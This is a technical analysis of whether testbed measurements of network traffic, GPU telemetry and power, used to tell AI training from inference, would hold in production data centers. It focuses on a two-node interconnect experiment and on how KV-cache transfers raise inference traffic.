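# Do testbed measurements of AI compute use hold in production data centers?

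## What is being verified, and what can change between a testbed and a data center

Verifying AI compute use means checking, from outside, what the operator of a data center does with its AI chips. Typically the operator claims that the chips answer users' requests and that none is helping to train a large new model. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a foreign government, has to find out whether these claims are true, usually without reading the operator's models, code and customer data, which the operator has good reasons to keep secret. Many proposals therefore rely on a signature, which is a measurable pattern in network traffic, chip readings or electric power that would show what kind of work is running.

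Research on verifying AI compute use is new. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, which inspectors could later compare with the operator's records of its training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) asks how a state could show that chips in known locations are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that an operator's declared uses comply with the rules and confirming that it has no undeclared uses. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two countries could cooperate on such checks.

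Researchers have begun to measure signatures, mostly on testbeds, which are small sets of machines on which they choose what runs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected about 117 hours of recordings from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, on machines with at most eight GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 1,610 recordings from a probe on a single GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, used two networked servers, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power readings. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, have in mind thousands of chips running for several months, and even one thousand chips running for one month come to 720,000 chip-hours.

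Testbed results transfer if a signature or threshold from the testbed gives the same answers, at known error rates, in a production data center, an operating facility that serves real users or trains real models. A large volume of data is not enough to establish this, since a thousand chips may do much the same thing all month. There is some evidence from production that training and inference (the running of a finished model) differ measurably. Patel and colleagues' 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Rahman and Tajdari cite, found that inference drew less power than training. But a difference between averages is not enough to make a detector. Measurements can also fail to transfer even when no operator is disguising its work, though deliberate disguise makes verification harder.

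### Training and serving

A language model consists of billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In a large run, many copies of the model work in parallel, each on its own share of the data. In each step, every copy makes predictions in a forward pass, then computes gradients in a backward pass. The gradients indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error. The copies then combine their gradients, which is called gradient synchronization, so that they all apply the same update. The next step can't start until the slowest GPU has finished. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

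Training alternates between computing and exchanging data, so its power draw follows a repeating cycle. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, the cycle repeats about once a second, with high power during the computation and low power during the exchange. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a study of how such loads appear in grid monitoring data, instead describes high, nearly constant power while the chips compute, then a brief, large spike when they synchronize. This disagreement over whether power falls or spikes during the exchange is a reason to want measurements from real facilities.

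Serving a user's request has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy computation. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the server stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Serving software adds and removes requests at every decode step, so Kimpson and colleagues model decode as power spread over a broad band of frequencies, with no regular cycle.

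Traffic also differs between training and serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate it for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (weights). At two bytes each, its gradients fill 1.34 terabytes, which a server or group of servers holding one copy of the model must both send and receive at every training step. If a step lasts ten seconds, this requires on the order of 10^11 bytes per second. By comparison, 72 GPUs that serve users and generate 10,000 tokens per second each need about 1.4 million bytes per second at two bytes per token, roughly 100,000 times less. However, the serving figure counts only tokens and applies only to traffic between copies of the model. A single copy can occupy dozens of GPUs or more, and these exchange data heavily in both training and serving.

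### The networks of an AI data center

How much of this traffic a verifier could observe depends on the wiring. The fastest links run inside a node (one server, usually with several GPUs). For A100-generation GPUs, Sarbakysh and Moskvin give bandwidths of about 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection, and about 32 for the ordinary PCIe connection that their own machines had.

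There are several networks outside the node. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by the Substack author nacicankaya, describes a compute fabric, which carries gradients and other intermediate results between GPUs, and a storage fabric, over which nodes read training data, load models and save checkpoints. A slower Ethernet network carries users' prompts, the model's answers and administrators' commands. Engineers call traffic that enters or leaves the data center north-south and traffic that stays within it east-west. There is far more east-west traffic than north-south.

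Data centers have no standard network layout. Some operators keep their networks physically separate, while others run storage and management traffic through shared switches. The traffic a sensor captures therefore depends on where it is installed. A tap on the links between racks captures traffic that leaves a rack but misses traffic that stays inside it. On a testbed of two servers, "traffic between nodes" means traffic on one cable, but in a data center it can mean traffic on several networks with different functions, and someone has to decide which of them the limit applies to.

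### Four families of method

Methods based on traffic volume count the bytes that cross a boundary, regardless of content. An interconnect limit caps that traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod. The bandwidth between a pod and the outside would be enough for prompts and answers but too low for gradients. Telemetry methods use the readings that a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes nine such readings every second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and processor use. External power measurement uses a sensor that the verifier owns, which can range from a probe on one GPU's supply cable to a meter on a building's main feed. Network taps copy the data on a link, or a fingerprint of it, so that a trusted cluster can later rerun some of the declared work and compare the results.

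Recomputation tests whether the chips did the specific work the operator declared. The other methods compare a reading with examples of training or permitted work, or with a limit derived from such examples, so their results depend on where the examples came from. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify chip activity from power and similar measures, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, because it could then collect correctly labeled examples of the work it would later have to recognize.

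A verifier doesn't have to classify every hour of every chip. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A classifier's mistakes therefore add up, because the remainder includes every hour of serving it wrongly flags and omits every hour of training it wrongly clears.

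### Five things behind a measured signature

A measured signature depends on the workload, the hardware and its layout, the path from chip to sensor, the instrument, and the decision threshold. A change in any one of them can break transfer. For a power meter, Kimpson and colleagues write most of this chain as an equation, which in slightly shortened form is

P_meter = h_ins * h_del * P_fac + η

P_fac is the power the facility draws, which the workload and hardware together determine. The term h_del describes how power supplies and distribution equipment change this signal before it reaches the meter, h_ins describes the meter's own averaging, and η is noise. The star stands for convolution, which here spreads each moment of the signal over the moments that follow. A detector then reduces the readings to a score and compares it with a threshold. A testbed experiment fixes all these terms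 at particular values, and a data center will have different ones.

The workload can change between a testbed and a data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that their tests leave out optimizations such as KV caching. An operator that runs prefill on some machines and decode on others has to send the KV cache between them, which creates traffic between nodes that would be absent from an experiment without such transfers. This moves the operator's traffic towards the training side of the limit even though it has trained nothing.

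Rahman and Tajdari tested the effect of hardware by fitting their classifier on one GPU model and trying it on another. Classifiers fitted on a single consumer GPU often got fewer than half of the cases right on data center GPUs, where random guessing would have got about half right. Fitting on eight GPU models and testing on a ninth gave at least 99.4 percent accuracy on undisguised work. So variety in the testbed helps a good deal, at least across chip types. The results don't establish whether it also helps across cluster layouts, because the largest machine tested had eight GPUs.

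A probe on the GPU's own cable is connected almost directly to the chip. A meter at the building's input is separated from the chip by power supplies, distribution equipment and sometimes energy storage. In their basic setting, Kimpson and colleagues assume that all this equipment passes the signal through unchanged, but they note that a large enough energy store would flatten the load entirely and erase the signature. An operator might install one without intending to hide anything, since the swings in training load already trouble grid engineers.

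The meter can do similar damage, and one that works well for billing could be useless for verification because it averages its readings over time. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of a rhythm of frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. For a training run with 0.9 steps per second and a meter that averages over one second, the factor is about 0.11. Strength in the power spectrum scales with the square of the amplitude, so only about 1 percent remains, in line with the hundredfold loss that Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation. At exactly one step per second, the rhythm disappears from the readings entirely.

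That leaves the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues choose a value v such that

Pr(V > v | permitted work) = α

where V is the detector's score and α, normally 1 percent, is the error they are prepared to accept. In practice v is the score that 99 percent of permitted recordings stay below. Their permitted recordings came from a simulation of serving whose strength they picked themselves, deliberately on the loud side. They point out that a verifier in the field would have to obtain the threshold from data it actually holds. If ordinary serving in some data center scores higher than the simulated kind, the same v will flag more than one recording in a hundred, although detector and meter are exactly as before.

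### False alarms and misses

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags permitted work, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work it flags. The opposite error is a miss, when training takes place and the detector does not flag it. Arms control has long struggled with both errors. In 1963, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so they could raise a false alarm over an earthquake or miss a test. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

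Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. On unseen recordings, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of non-training work and missed 1.1 percent of training. They suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a cloud company would not want to keep flagging paying customers. Moving from a testbed to production is worse than a badly placed threshold because it can raise both error rates at once. If real serving looks more like training than the test workloads did, and real training looks less like the training in the testbed, the two ranges of scores overlap and no threshold separates them properly.

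In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) stated that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power. Figures have since appeared, but in different units. Rahman and Tajdari, who use power alongside other readings, count errors per 30-second window, while Kimpson and colleagues mostly count them per five-minute recording. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which measures the current a GPU draws, reports a rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work under continuous monitoring.

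## The two-node experiment on network traffic

An interconnect limit only works if training sends far more data between nodes than inference does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on real GPUs in a study that the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in July 2026. Aaron Scher, of Scher and Thiergart, supervised the project. The two researchers call their work a starting point and are more confident in its conclusions than in its individual details. They measured a very large gap between training and inference traffic, but whether it holds in production data centers depends on those details, above all on what each node was running.

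### The cluster and the workloads

The cluster consisted of two nodes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each node had two Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which exchanged data over ordinary PCIe. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the nodes and could carry at most 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. The cluster had no InfiniBand, a faster type of network common in large AI clusters.

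For training, they fine-tuned (further trained) two existing language models. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for 400 steps on C4, a collection of web text. The other was a small Mixtral model with 3.7 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its specialized parts. Both runs split the model's weights across all four GPUs, so the GPUs had to fetch missing weights from one another during the forward pass and exchange gradients during the backward pass.

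To test inference, the researchers sent requests at a steady rate to three models that produced text, images and short videos. They also tried DiLoCo, a form of training in which the nodes rarely communicate, and their alerts still detected it.

A small program on each node read the counters of the network card and the PCIe connection, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. The graphs show five-minute averages, each of about 20 readings. Training exchanges data in bursts that last milliseconds and nearly reach the link's full speed, so averaging flattens them into a steady line. The experiment can therefore show whether the volume of traffic differs, but not whether a verifier could recognize training by the timing of its bursts.

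### Measured traffic and the proposed alerts

| Workload | Model and task | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | about 1 GB/s in one graph, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
| Text | Llama 2 70B, answers of up to 1,024 tokens | about 10 kB/s |
| Images | Stable Diffusion XL, 1024 × 1024 pixels | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video | Wan2.2, clips of about five seconds | below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

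Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't explain why training traffic is two to three times higher in some graphs than in another. The difference matters little here because even the lowest training figure is about 100,000 times the figure for text.

They propose two alerts, one for sustained traffic above 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. They also say a hard cap of 1 MB/s would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. A rough calculation supports this. The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so exchanging them once at 1 MB/s would take about four and a half hours, and 400 steps would take 74 days.

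The two alerts don't quite match. Two gigabytes an hour is an average of 0.56 MB/s, so a service that steadily sends 0.8 MB/s stays below the first threshold but exceeds the second. The researchers chose the thresholds from their own runs, partly by looking at the graphs, and describe them as specific to these models and this cluster. They report no false-alarm rate, and they set and tested the thresholds on the same recordings, so the results are little evidence of how often the alerts would go off on other people's inference.

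Loading a model's weights onto the GPUs, which is permitted and has to happen before the model can answer anything, did break the limit. The weights of Llama 2 70B take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so loading them at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, or passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts. They also point out that loading sends data in only one direction, whereas training sends it both ways. In production, operators would need the exception regularly, because they load weights whenever they bring another server into use or switch models.

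### What crossed the link during inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin write in their methods section that Llama 2 70B ran on a single node, and this is almost certainly right. The model's 140 gigabytes fit into the node's 160 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers list as a limitation that all their models fit on one or two GPUs. However, one of their figure captions calls the text workload "distributed inference", which could mean that they spread the model over both nodes.

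The measured traffic supports the same conclusion. If each node had held half of the model's layers, the first would have had to send its intermediate result to the second for every token. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language models, gives the size of such a result as the number of tokens times the model's width times the bytes per value. Llama 2 70B has a width of 8,192, so each token would require about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per value. The text workload ran at 0.5 queries per second with answers of about 500 words, or roughly 650 tokens. At that rate, the first node would have sent 325 tokens' results per second, or more than 5 MB/s, even without the prompts. The measured rate was about 500 times lower.

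Prompts and finished answers fit the measurement much better. Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, sent school mathematics problems to several language models and recorded an average of 7,593 bytes for a prompt and its response together. At 0.5 queries per second, this would be 3.8 kB/s. Longer answers could account for much of the difference from the measured 10 kB/s. The brief spikes "as requests arrive" mentioned in the caption also fit this explanation. The network card whose counters the program read therefore probably carried requests and answers, plus the model's weights at the start. "Distributed" may only mean that the requests came from another machine.

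The training runs therefore differ from the text inference workload both in the kind of work and in splitting a single model between the two nodes. The split probably makes little difference to training traffic. If each node had instead held a complete copy of Llama 3.1 8B and the copies had exchanged 16 gigabytes of gradients every ten seconds, each node would still have sent 1.6 GB/s.

It makes a large difference for inference. The 5 MB/s calculated above is five times the proposed alert level, so an operator who split an ordinary text service over these two nodes would set off the alarm without training anything. The verifier could raise the threshold, since training at 2 GB/s would still send about 400 times as much as the text service. But that margin is much smaller than 100,000, and the 5 MB/s assumes a light load of half a query per second.

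### The remark about KV caching

Sarbakysh and Moskvin state that they left out KV caching. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with their text workload, which ran on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. According to the vLLM documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the program's KV cache manager sets up its entire pool of cache blocks when it starts. In *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a user asks why a model with 7 billion parameters occupies 23 gigabytes and is told that vLLM reserves memory for the KV cache in advance. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 2 70B would have left at most 20 gigabytes for the KV cache on the A100 node.

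"KV caching" refers to several practices, most of which cause no traffic between machines. While a server generates an answer, the cache for that request stays in GPU memory. With prefix caching, the server also keeps the cache after the request ends and reuses it for later requests that begin with the same text, such as a standard set of instructions. Modular, which makes competing software, says prefix caching is usually on by default. The traffic on the Ethernet link would have been nearly the same whether the researchers left it on or switched it off, because the stored blocks were on the node that used them.

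Traffic between nodes appears when the cache has to move from one machine to another, as it does when prefill and decode run on different machines. vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)* describes a connector that transfers the cache between two copies of the program. In the standard arrangement, according to vLLM, the cache flows only from prefill to decode. A text model on a single node had no second machine to send its cache to. The experiment probably lacked this transfer, and the remark makes more sense if it refers to that.

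The experiment measured inference traffic without prefill-decode separation or expert parallelism over many GPUs, the two arrangements most likely to raise it. This is a serious gap in a test of whether testbed results hold in production, because an interconnect limit depends on inference traffic being low. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, a report on inference benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers use both arrangements in production.

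### How close image generation came to the limit

The experiment was partly meant to test Scher and Thiergart's concern that a limit designed for text might rule out models that produce images, audio or video. Video caused little trouble, because clips take so long to compute that the node seldom sends one. Images came closer to the limit. At 0.5 queries per second, traffic peaked at about 700 kB/s, or 1.4 megabytes per image. That is plausible for a compressed file, since an uncompressed 1024 × 1024 color image takes up 3.1 megabytes.

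If traffic grows in proportion to the number of requests, it reaches 1 MB/s at

0.5 × (1,000 / 700) ≈ 0.71 images per second

or about 43 a minute, which is only 43 percent more than the rate in the test. The hourly alert is stricter. Two gigabytes correspond to about 1,430 images of this size, and a service running at 0.5 images per second produces 1,800 in an hour. On this arithmetic, the tested workload would have set off the volume alert if it had run for a full hour.

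These figures are rough, so the true crossing point could be higher or lower. The 700 kB/s is a peak, and if the average was well below it, each image accounts for fewer bytes and the hourly total may have stayed under 2 gigabytes. A different file format could make the images several times smaller. The two A100s may also have been producing images at close to their maximum speed, in which case additional requests would queue and the traffic would level off. On the other hand, several images finishing at the same moment push the peak up faster than the average, and a production node with eight newer GPUs could produce far more images than the test node.

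Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that image generation stays below the limit, which is true at the rate they tested if the limit is 1 MB/s, the value they used. But they also give 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s) as a reasonable range for an agreed limit. The lower end, which Scher and Thiergart had also suggested for illustration, is less than a fifth of the image workload's peak of 700 kB/s. Training's 2 GB/s is still nearly 3,000 times that peak, though the graph's caption describes the gap as roughly an order of magnitude.

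The researchers recommend basing the limit on the number of queries and the size of the content. This would reduce false alarms, but the verifier would need to know roughly how much the operator's customers request and would have to revise the limit as demand grew.

### The estimate for DeepSeek-R1

Four GPUs can't train or serve a model of the size that an agreement would be concerned with, which is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin add their calculation for DeepSeek-R1. Written out in full, it is:

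Training: 2 × (671 × 10^9 parameters × 2 bytes) / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

Inference: 72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

They round these to 10^11 and 10^6. The leading 2 in the first line counts both sending and receiving.

The training figure comes from multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes per parameter. Avesani and colleagues warn that this gives only the size of the data the machines have to exchange. The traffic on a given link also depends on how the operator divides the model, how the machines combine their gradients and how the network connects them. For ordinary training, the estimate is low in one respect. Scher and Thiergart treat one copy sent and one received as the minimum per worker, and note that the common method of passing gradients around a ring requires more traffic. Training methods that synchronize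 less often or compress the gradients send less data.

If a copy of the model occupies 16 servers with eight GPUs each, every server handles a sixteenth of the gradients, or about 1.7 × 10^10 bytes per second. The researchers call the ten-second step "a reasonable order of magnitude". Scher and Thiergart used 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B. A step ten times longer would cut the traffic to a tenth, which would still be thousands of times the inference figure.

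The researchers attribute the inference speed of 10,000 tokens per second to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports measurements from May 2026 that range from 49 to 14,659 tokens per second per GPU, counting prompts and answers together. The highest speeds come from serving very many users at once, each of them slowly. The researchers' figure is near the top of the range, and using the maximum instead would raise the traffic only to 2.1 MB/s.

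The figure of two bytes per token is less certain. It is about right for the bare token: Scher and Thiergart calculate 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and expect that compression could reduce this greatly. But the testbed sent far more per token. If the 10 kB/s for text came from 0.5 queries per second, each query took 20 kilobytes, or roughly 10 to 30 bytes per token depending on prompt length. Most of that must be packaging, such as message headers and encryption. At 20 bytes per token, the 72 GPUs would need 14 MB/s, and training traffic would exceed inference traffic by a factor of nearly 20,000 instead of 100,000 or more.

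Even the lower figure of 1.4 MB/s is above the testbed's alert threshold of 1 MB/s. By the researchers' own estimate, a threshold that suited nodes with two GPUs would therefore flag a fully loaded 72-GPU node running only inference. The ratio between training and inference traffic may well carry over, but a verifier would at least have to scale the threshold with the number of GPUs behind the link.

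The SemiAnalysis benchmark runs that reached these speeds also produced traffic that the estimate leaves out. They used prefill-decode separation, and their GPUs exchanged data about 120 times in each forward pass. A rack like the GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through its own fast links, so an operator can keep these exchanges inside the rack, where a limit on traffic crossing the rack's boundary would not count them. A B200 server has only eight GPUs, so any exchange among more than eight goes over Ethernet and would count in full toward a limit on traffic crossing the server's boundary.

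### Other stated limits, and the case for better hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their cluster differs greatly from a production one, which often serves a model from dozens of GPUs and divides it in several ways at once. Their workloads were mostly standard benchmarks and excluded research experiments, which use a significant share of AI chips, and non-AI work such as weather simulation. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference with a small amount of conventional training, or LoRA, which adjusts only a small fraction of the weights. Both could send much less data between nodes than the measured runs, so a limit on that traffic might not restrict them.

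The monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the PCIe connection, because the test workloads used nothing else. A complete version would have to cover every physical network card and the management networks. The monitor also ran as ordinary software on the operator's machines, where an operator could falsify the readings. The researchers therefore consider it unfit for production, though it might work as a voluntary confidence-building measure.

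They expect similar results on newer GPUs with NVLink and faster networks, and rerunning the experiment on that hardware is first on their list of next steps. They base this expectation on their general argument, without a separate one for newer hardware. The general argument is that copies of a model in training have to combine their gradients on any hardware, while copies that serve users don't need to communicate. They also rely on calculations by Scher and Thiergart and on published information about the networks in production systems. This reasoning is convincing for traffic between complete copies. It doesn't cover traffic between the GPUs that run a single copy, and faster hardware encourages operators to serve larger models from more GPUs.

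Better hardware also raises traffic from both training and inference. Training steps get shorter, so the same gradients cross the link more often, and each GPU generates more tokens and images per second. Scher and Thiergart based their inference figure on 5,000 tokens per second from 16 GPUs, or about 310 each, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000 each, for a different model on newer chips. On those figures, an honest operator needs 32 times as much traffic per GPU, so a limit fixed in bytes per second can become too tight even if training still sends far more than inference.

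## How KV caching changes inference traffic

In the two-node experiment, the KV cache of a text request almost certainly stayed on the node that computed it, so it added nothing to the traffic between the nodes. But large services often send the cache between machines. The cache is tens of thousands of times larger than the text it represents, so moving it can raise an honest operator's inference traffic to the level that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for training.

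### What the cache holds

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every attention layer it computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for the token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of all tokens so far, which gives each of them a weight, and adds up their values in proportion to the weights. For token number t, one attention unit computes

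output = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + ... + w_t v_t, with w_i proportional to exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

where q_t is the query of the current token, k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the query and key vectors.

To produce each new token, the model uses the keys and values of every earlier token, but only the newest query. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the answer grows. A server without a cache would recompute them for each new token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the model would process 1,000 tokens to produce the first token of the answer, 1,001 to produce the second, and so on, for a total of 624,750. With a cache, it processes the prompt once and then one token at a time, for a total of 1,499.

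The cache takes up memory, and reading it takes time. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that with caching, the chip multiplies a matrix by a single vector instead of multiplying large matrices together. This requires much less arithmetic for each byte read, so memory speed becomes the main limit on decode.

### The size of the cache

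For most models the size follows from a short formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. KV heads are the parallel parts of a layer that keep their own keys and values, and the head dimension is the number of values in each key. Llama 2 70B, the text model in the two-node experiment, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per value this gives

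2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 328 kilobytes per token. Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) work through the same case in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, and arrive at 1.34 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens. Their table of reference sizes is less reliable than their formula. For a smaller model it lists 0.25 gigabytes where the formula gives 0.54.

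A 1,000-token prompt thus produces a 328 MB cache. Sending it to another node under the experiment's limit of 1 MB/s would take almost five and a half minutes, and the user would have to wait that long for the answer to continue. A node that prefilled 10,000 tokens per second and sent all the resulting cache to other nodes would need 3.3 GB/s, slightly more than the 2 to 3 GB/s shown in most of the experiment's training graphs.

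A rate of 10,000 tokens per second suits a server with eight GPUs better than the testbed's two-GPU nodes, but even the testbed's light load would have exceeded the limit if one node had prefilled the prompts and the other had generated the answers. At 0.5 queries per second and an average of 1,000 tokens per prompt, sending the cache between the nodes would have added 164 MB/s of traffic. This is 164 times the proposed limit and about a twelfth of training traffic at 2 GB/s.

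The size of the cache depends heavily on how the model's attention is designed. DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter vector. Zhao and colleagues give its cache as 70,272 bytes per token, compared with 516,096 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters. The formula above doesn't apply to latent attention, but the figure can be checked with the dimensions in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026). Each of the 61 layers stores 512 compressed values and 64 that encode the token's position, so at two bytes per value the total is (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272. LMSYS stores one byte per value, which halves the total to 35,136. A verifier would therefore need to know how the model stores attention data and at what precision, because the number of parameters is a poor predictor of the traffic.

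### Where the cache goes

The KV cache matters for an interconnect limit only when it crosses the boundary that the limit covers, and whether it does depends on how the operator uses the cache.

| Practice | What moves | Crosses a node boundary? | Crosses a pod boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache stays on the GPU that computed it | nothing | no | no |
| Prefix reuse | the shared part of the cache, unless the request goes to the node that holds it | only if another node holds the cache | only if another pod holds it |
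| Offload to memory or storage | blocks of cache, out and back in | no for the node's own memory; yes for shared memory or storage | depends on where the memory or storage is |
| Prefill-decode separation | the cache of every prompt | yes, if the phases run on different nodes | only if the phases run in different pods |

Prefix reuse can cover most of a prompt. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform that serves Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two sample requests in the paper, of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens, share their first 6,144 tokens, so the server can reuse nearly all of the earlier prefill. If the scheduler sends the later request to the node that already holds those tokens, nothing has to cross the network. But that node may be busy, and some text is requested too often for one copy to be enough. In Kimi's data, over half of the cached blocks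 were never used again, while others were used tens of thousands of times. The platform copies the most popular blocks to several nodes, which creates network traffic that can't be attributed to any single request.

Offloading frees GPU memory by moving the cache elsewhere until the conversation continues. If the cache goes to the same server's main memory, it travels over PCIe inside the node. Zhao and colleagues report that loading it back can use tens of gigabytes per second of bandwidth and saturate the PCIe connection. A limit on traffic between nodes would not cover this transfer, but a monitor that also counts PCIe traffic, like the one in the testbed, would record far more traffic than it did in the experiment.

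Storage is usually on other machines. DeepSeek's storage system reaches more than 40 GiB/s (about 43 GB/s) per node for cache lookups, according to the company's *open infra index*, an overview of its published software. The system also loads training data and saves checkpoints. Whether its traffic counts toward an interconnect limit depends on the network layout. In the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, each node had a separate 400-gigabit link for storage.

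Prefill-decode separation creates the most regular transfers, one for every prompt. In Mooncake, the chosen prefill node first loads any reusable prefix, possibly from another server's memory. It then computes the cache for the rest of the prompt, streaming finished layers to the chosen decode node as it works. Once the whole cache has arrived, the decode node adds the request to its next batch and begins to generate. Reusing a prefix saves computation but not necessarily traffic, because the decode node still needs the prefix's keys and values. A prefix stored on a third machine may have to cross the network twice, first to the prefill node and then to the decode node.

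In 2024 Qin and colleagues wrote that engineers still disagreed about whether prefill and decode need to run on separate machines. The alternative is to cut long prompts into chunks and process them together with decode on the same machine, so the cache never has to leave it. In April 2026 *Prefill-as-a-Service*, by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, called separation the standard for large-scale serving. Moonshot helped popularize the method and may be inclined to call it standard, but Zhao and colleagues confirm that DeepSeek uses it in production, and SemiAnalysis reports that the leading American developers do too.

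An operator under a tight limit could return to running prefill and decode on one machine, but would probably handle fewer requests. Under real workloads, Mooncake enabled Kimi to handle 75 percent more requests. That gain comes from the whole design, including its shared cache, so the loss from giving up only the separation could be smaller.

### What production figures imply

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. In the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025 (UTC+8), the service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. It found the keys and values for 342 billion of the input tokens (56.3 percent) in a cache on disk. On average, each prefill node handled 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached tokens, and each decode node generated 14,800.

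The daily totals require about 95 prefill nodes and 131 decode nodes, for a total of 227 with rounding. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the day's cost as $87,072 at $2 per GPU-hour, which also comes to 227 nodes with eight GPUs each.

They also allow an estimate of the traffic. If a prefill node sends the cache for all its input tokens at two bytes per value, it sends

73,700 × 70,272 ≈ 5.2 × 10^9 bytes per second

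or 5.2 GB/s. If the decode nodes instead fetch the reused prefixes from storage themselves, the prefill node sends only what it has newly computed, about 2.3 GB/s. Storing one byte per value would halve both figures. The likely range is therefore 1.1 to 5.2 GB/s per prefill node, although this comes from token counts and nobody measured it on a cable.

Honest serving at DeepSeek could therefore have sent as much data between nodes as training did in the experiment. A fairer comparison uses the same model for training and serving. Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-R1, with one copy spread over 16 servers and ten seconds per step, training moves about 17 GB/s in and out of each server, which is 3 to 15 times the cache traffic of a prefill node. When only prompts and answers were counted as serving traffic, as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the factor was about 100,000.

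An independent deployment gives a similar result. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, ran DeepSeek's model on 12 cloud servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The deployment processed 52,300 input tokens per second per server. At two bytes per value, this corresponds to 3.7 GB/s of KV cache per server.

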